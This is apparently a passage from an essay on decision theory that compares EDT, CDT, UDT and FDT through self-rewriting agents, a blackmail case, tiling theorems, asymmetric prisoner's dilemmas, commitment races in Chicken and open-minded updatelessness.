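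Unlimited intelligence also removes one practical reason for updating. An ordinary agent can't list all the beliefs she might come to hold, so it is easier for her to learn first and then decide. An agent with unlimited computing power could choose a complete policy at the outset. But she could only calculate which policy her prior favours, not whether she should trust that prior. If her prior included Lizard World, she would work out exactly what the lizards wanted and keep doing it on Earth.

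## An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure

A UDT agent who keeps obeying the lizards is acting on beliefs she held before she learned anything. An EDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would also bind herself to a fixed set of beliefs, but they would be the ones she holds when she rewrites it.

Let K be everything she knows today. She can install any policy π, which assigns an act to each observation o that she might make later. Under EDT, installing a policy is an act like any other, and its value is

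V(π) = E[U ∣ install π, K] = Σ P(o ∣ install π, K) × E[U ∣ o, install π, K]

where the sum runs over the possible later observations. She installs the policy with the highest total. If she kept following EDT instead, then on making a particular observation she would ignore the rest of the sum and maximise that one term. The policy she installs may do worse on that term if this makes other terms larger or bad observations less likely. It is therefore updateless about whatever she learns after today. But K appears in every term, so the policy gives no weight to possibilities she has already ruled out. Writers on the subject call the result "son of EDT".

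The agent departs from EDT only when its response to one observation bears on what happens in other possible situations, usually because someone has predicted that response. Otherwise, each response affects only one term in the expected-utility calculation, and the best policy is to do what EDT recommends.

### Before and after the demand

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which the timing of the rewrite matters. A trading program has made a fortune. A researcher who can read its source code has written a computer virus that will crash the market, costing the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the program can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious, so he releases it only if he predicts that the program will pay.

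Soares and Fallenstein use the case against CDT, but an EDT program also pays once the virus is out, because paying costs it $50 million less than refusing. Suppose that the researcher's forecasts are right 99% of the time whatever the program's policy, and that they allow for any rewriting the program will do. Before it hears from him, the average costs are

Cost(pay) = 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million

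Cost(refuse) = 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million

An EDT program that rewrites itself at this point installs a policy of refusing. If it waits until the demand arrives, K includes the fact that the virus is out. Paying then costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it installs a policy of paying this researcher. The first calculation still holds for later blackmailers, so the new program pays him and refuses anyone who tries the same thing afterwards. (Someone facing Newcomb's transparent boxes likewise installs one-boxing before she looks, but not for a full box she has already seen.)

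There may also be a period when the researcher has made his forecast and the program doesn't yet know the result. EDT and CDT recommend different rewrites during this period:

| When the program rewrites itself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | refuse | refuse |
| After the forecast, before the program knows the result | pay | refuse |
| After the demand arrives | pay | pay |

In the middle row, a CDT program reasons that it can no longer influence the forecast and that paying is cheaper if the virus is out. An EDT program treats its rewrite as evidence of what the researcher forecast, so it still expects to lose $99 million if it installs a policy of paying. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern with twins. Suppose someone copies an agent, and a programmer can then change the original before it plays a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. CDT recommends making the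 original defect. An EDT agent that rewrites itself at that stage makes itself cooperate if its copy has the same opportunity and it expects the copy to make the same choice.

### What a late start costs

A program that had followed UDT from the start would refuse even after the demand arrived. It would lose $150 million in the rare cases where the researcher misjudged it, but on average it would save $97.5 million compared with a program that rewrote itself too late.

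Suppose an EDT agent becomes able to rewrite her own decision procedure on Monday. She will pay a driver who rescues her from the desert on Tuesday, but not the one who brought her to the city on Sunday through a rare misjudgement and is still waiting to be paid. This looks arbitrary, but her explanation is that on Monday she already knew Sunday's driver had saved her, while her rescue on Tuesday still depended on what kind of person she was.

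In return for what she loses, she keeps everything she learned before Monday. She knows she lives on Earth, so she makes no sacrifices for Lizard World. She also won't pay a predictor just because she once thought 91 might be prime.

Even for future decisions, son of EDT may differ from updateless EDT, because installing a policy can be evidence of different things from having it. Suppose the agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against the stranger who makes the same choice as she does 80% of the time, and he can't rewrite himself. If she played without rewriting herself, she would cooperate. But if what she installs today is no evidence about what he will do, installing defection earns her $1,000 more than installing cooperation, whichever he chooses, so she installs defection. In a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader argues that son of EDT is not updateless EDT,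 and that even an updateless EDT agent probably wouldn't install updateless EDT. The reader's reason is that choosing a successor is a different decision from the one the successor will make.

### A standard of choice and a procedure worth installing

Suppose the trading program rewrites itself in time, and the researcher releases the virus anyway. The program refuses and loses $150 million. Someone who accepts EDT as the standard of rational choice can say that installing the policy was rational but that the refusal is irrational.

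This answer depends on distinguishing a standard for what makes a choice rational from a procedure for making choices. Ethicists draw the same distinction: a utilitarian may think the right act is the one with the best consequences, and still advise people to follow simple rules, because calculating consequences takes time and other people distrust those who do it. MacAskill complained that FDT's defenders usually ask which procedure is best, while philosophers propose EDT and CDT as standards for judging acts. If he is right, it is odd to treat FDT as their rival. A supporter of CDT and a supporter of UDT can both want to build a machine that takes one box, even when the boxes are transparent.

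FDT's defenders don't accept this division of labour. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative principle for action as well as a design for machines. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* quotes their argument that a theory that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible deserves credit for recognising its flaws but is "not a strong candidate for the normative theory of rational choice." They are discussing CDT, but an EDT agent who expects to meet predictors would also want to change its decision procedure.

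Critics reply that a standard can recommend using some other procedure without refuting itself, as utilitarianism does. They add that violating Guaranteed Payoffs, as UDT does when it recommends the box with the bomb, is a worse fault. Defenders answer that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would install a procedure that also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. They say she would then have given up what made CDT attractive and be left with a clumsier version of UDT, so she might as well adopt UDT outright. The critics don't see why a procedure's clumsiness should count against the standard that recommended it.

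By this point the two sides are weighing one intuition against another. Some people suspect that no standard can satisfy both intuitions. They compare this to voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings meets every condition on a short list of reasonable ones.

The charge of self-abandonment is weaker against EDT than it sounds. An agent who installs a new procedure because of V(π) is following EDT in doing so, and if we trust EDT's other recommendations, it is hard to see why we should distrust this one. The drawback of this reply is that if agents could rewrite themselves easily, those who followed EDT would soon stop using it wherever it disagrees with UDT about future forecasts. EDT would still be a standard for judging choices in those cases, but its followers would have arranged not to make the choices it recommends.

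### Reading the theories as accounts of commitment

The July essay that introduced Bomb* proposes a way to keep both answers. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate subject, "commitment theory", would cover how to bind one's future self. FDT and UDT would belong to commitment theory.

The essay describes "the great commitment", a resolution to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to doing. Someone who has made it pays the driver in the city even though she thinks the payment is irrational, much as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before. According to the essay, this leads to the same acts as FDT without any talk of changing the past. The essay acknowledges that it is a psychological question whether a real person could stick to the commitment while looking at a live bomb.

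It also claims that making the commitment is good by definition, which is not quite true for an EDT agent. She has reason to commit to the policy that is best given what she knows now, but the great commitment also covers policies that would have been best given what she knew earlier. If Nesov's predictor has already told her that she lost the toss, EDT gives her no reason to commit to paying.

The essay answers a similar worry about CDT by saying that nobody has predicted humans accurately enough for the starting date to matter. This is plausible for humans but less so for software. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

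### When an agent approves of its successors

If it counts against a decision theory that an agent using it would want to abandon it, UDT's defenders need to show that a UDT agent wouldn't want to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove several results of this kind. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to remove it from its later selves.

The simplest result is that an agent using the version of UDT that selects a complete policy never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided the world is fair. A fair world is one where a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Instead of following a policy that includes rewriting itself, the agent could pretend to make the changes and then act as the rewritten agent would have acted. Its outward behaviour would be the same, so the two policies are equally good.

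Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self. They think a realistic result must allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its successor will do, so they turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget which, and then choose again, knowing it is your second try. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be the probability that your other choice is red, and suppose your current choice gives you no evidence about it. Red is then worth 5r dollars in expectation and green 10(1 − r) dollars, so you press red if r is above two thirds. An agent who foresaw this would want to change her procedure. One of the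 theorems excludes cases like this by assumption, and Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself only because they assumed it considers its own decisions good.

Their main theorem assumes less about this and more about how the agent reasons. It says that this version of UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if:

1. Each rewrite changes a single later response, and that response is not another rewrite.
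2. Making the rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving the same response anyway.
3. The agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as if it had already worked out the best combination of both choices.
4. The later choice that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with the best present act.
5. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT's rule later, though it needn't know which act the rule will select.

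Demski and colleagues call the third assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also expect that the first could be relaxed considerably. The second matters most for the comparison with EDT, because it excludes the stranger who can't rewrite himself. Installing defection against him gives no evidence of what he will do, but pretending to install it and then defecting does. The theorem and the reader's objection are therefore compatible, and the only remaining dispute is how often the real world is fair in this sense.

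### The guard and the inmate

Some critics argue that FDT fails its own test of self-endorsement. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy. One, chosen at random, plays as a guard and the other as an inmate. Each learns her role before choosing, and the guard always does one unit better than the inmate would in the same position.

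| Inmate's payoff, guard's payoff | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the published equation, an FDT agent who learns that she is the guard considers changing only what her decision function outputs for the input "guard". Her copy's act depends on the output for "inmate", and neither output follows from the other, because a function can consistently give different outputs for the two inputs. So she holds her copy's choice fixed and defects, and her copy reasons the same way. They average −0.5, while two agents who always cooperated would average 3.5. Anyone who expected to play this game would therefore install a policy of cooperating.

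Intervening on one output does not change the other, even if both have a common source in the agent's way of reasoning, because the intervention cuts the first output off from that source.

An EDT agent doesn't have this difficulty, because her choice as a guard can be evidence about her copy's choice as an inmate even if neither choice logically determines the other. Suppose her copy makes the same choice as her with probability m, whether she cooperates or defects. The guard's expected value is then 8m − 4 if she cooperates and 6(1 − m) if she defects, so she cooperates if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. The inmate's threshold is the same.

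A reader pointed out that the version of FDT Yudkowsky and Soares prefer selects policies, so it compares complete rules for both roles and cooperates. The essay's author accepted the correction, which means the objection applies to the published equation but not to every form of FDT. UDT had the same fault until Dai's 2010 revision, which also fixed it by selecting policies.

### Racing to commit

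These arguments suggest that an agent who can rewrite herself should become updateless as soon as possible. Martín Soto argues against this in the 2024 essay on updatelessness, mainly because of what happens when several agents try it at once.

Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs to each driver are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
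|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then responds as well as she can, is easy to exploit, because the other driver only has to commit to going straight and she will swerve. So she would like to commit first. If she thinks there is a 95% chance that he will swerve, going straight has an expected value of 0.45 for her and swerving −0.05. But if he thinks the same about her, he also commits to going straight, and they crash.

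An updateful agent can lose the advantage by thinking about the other driver as well as by looking at him. She may work out that he has probably committed himself already, and if she does, she will give way. She may therefore want to commit herself before she thinks any further. The result is a race in which each agent tries to decide on less information than the other.

Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, but replies that the agent's past self still has to decide which later acts should depend on which information. Making them depend on too much lets others exploit the agent, while making them depend on too little prevents it from correcting a mistake. Agents with different priors will make this decision differently, and there is no guarantee that their policies will be compatible. An agent that has thought about commitment races for only three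 seconds can't know what it may have overlooked.

Another reader proposed a way to discourage bullies. When the agent meets a driver who has committed himself to going straight, she goes straight too, just often enough to make him regret it. With the payoffs above, a probability slightly above 1/11 leaves him worse off than if both had swerved. At 10%, this policy lowers her average payoff in these encounters by 0.9 compared with always swerving. It works if he foresaw it and cares about the consequences. But Soto points out that the driver may also have planned to punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own.

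Soto thinks people confuse two types of task when they assume, as they often do, that superintelligent agents would find a way out of such conflicts. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player becomes more intelligent, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't, because the opponent improves too. Greater intelligence would help agents find reliable ways to cooperate, but it would also help each of them get a little more than its share. Soto considers it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

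It is also uncertain which agents would last longer. A gambler who stakes all her money on each favourable bet has the highest expected wealth, but she usually goes broke sooner than one who stakes only part of her money. Soto compares the updateless agent to the first gambler because it stakes everything on its prior. An updateful agent avoids the worst losses, though others may gradually take most of what it has.

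### Updating on some things and not others

An agent can update on some things and not others. Son of EDT, for example, uses everything the agent knew before the rewrite but treats later observations as UDT would. Other partly updateless agents might update on their own calculations but not on what they see, or on everything except the commitments of other agents. These agents can't all be ranked by how much they update, because two agents may each update on something the other ignores.

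*Understanding Trust* uses a version of counterfactual mugging to illustrate how an agent might decide what to update on. The predictor's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, the predictor asks her for $10, and if it lands tails, the predictor pays her $100 if she would have paid after heads. Suppose the predictor considers only what she would have done after the practice tosses she actually saw. Her best policy is then to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, her estimate is 9/10, so she pays. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, so she refuses.

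Suppose instead that the predictor makes her chance of getting the $100 equal to her overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses she might have seen. She should then pay no matter what she has seen. As with the signal that was right 75% of the time, she should update only on what the predictor holds fixed.

This rule is of little use to an agent who hasn't imagined the predictor. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents who assign no probability to some possibilities because they haven't conceived of them. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, she revises her prior to include it and reconsiders her commitments using the revised prior. For example, the driver who gave a 95% chance to the other swerving may never have considered that he might commit himself without looking. Once she does, she may decide that she should have started at 60%. Going straight is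 then worth −3.4 and swerving −0.4, so she drops her commitment. But if she had allowed for such drivers from the start and had still chosen to go straight, meeting one would not release her from her commitment.

Soto doubts that this removes the conflict between learning and committing, since others may be able to exploit an agent's willingness to reconsider. A reader replied that the agent can take any specific danger of exploitation into account when she reconsiders, and that without a specific danger she has no good reason to keep the old prior. Soto also thinks that only a completely updateless agent never has a reason to bind her later selves, so a partly updateless agent who can rewrite herself will sometimes want to give up the open-mindedness that protects her from a bad prior.
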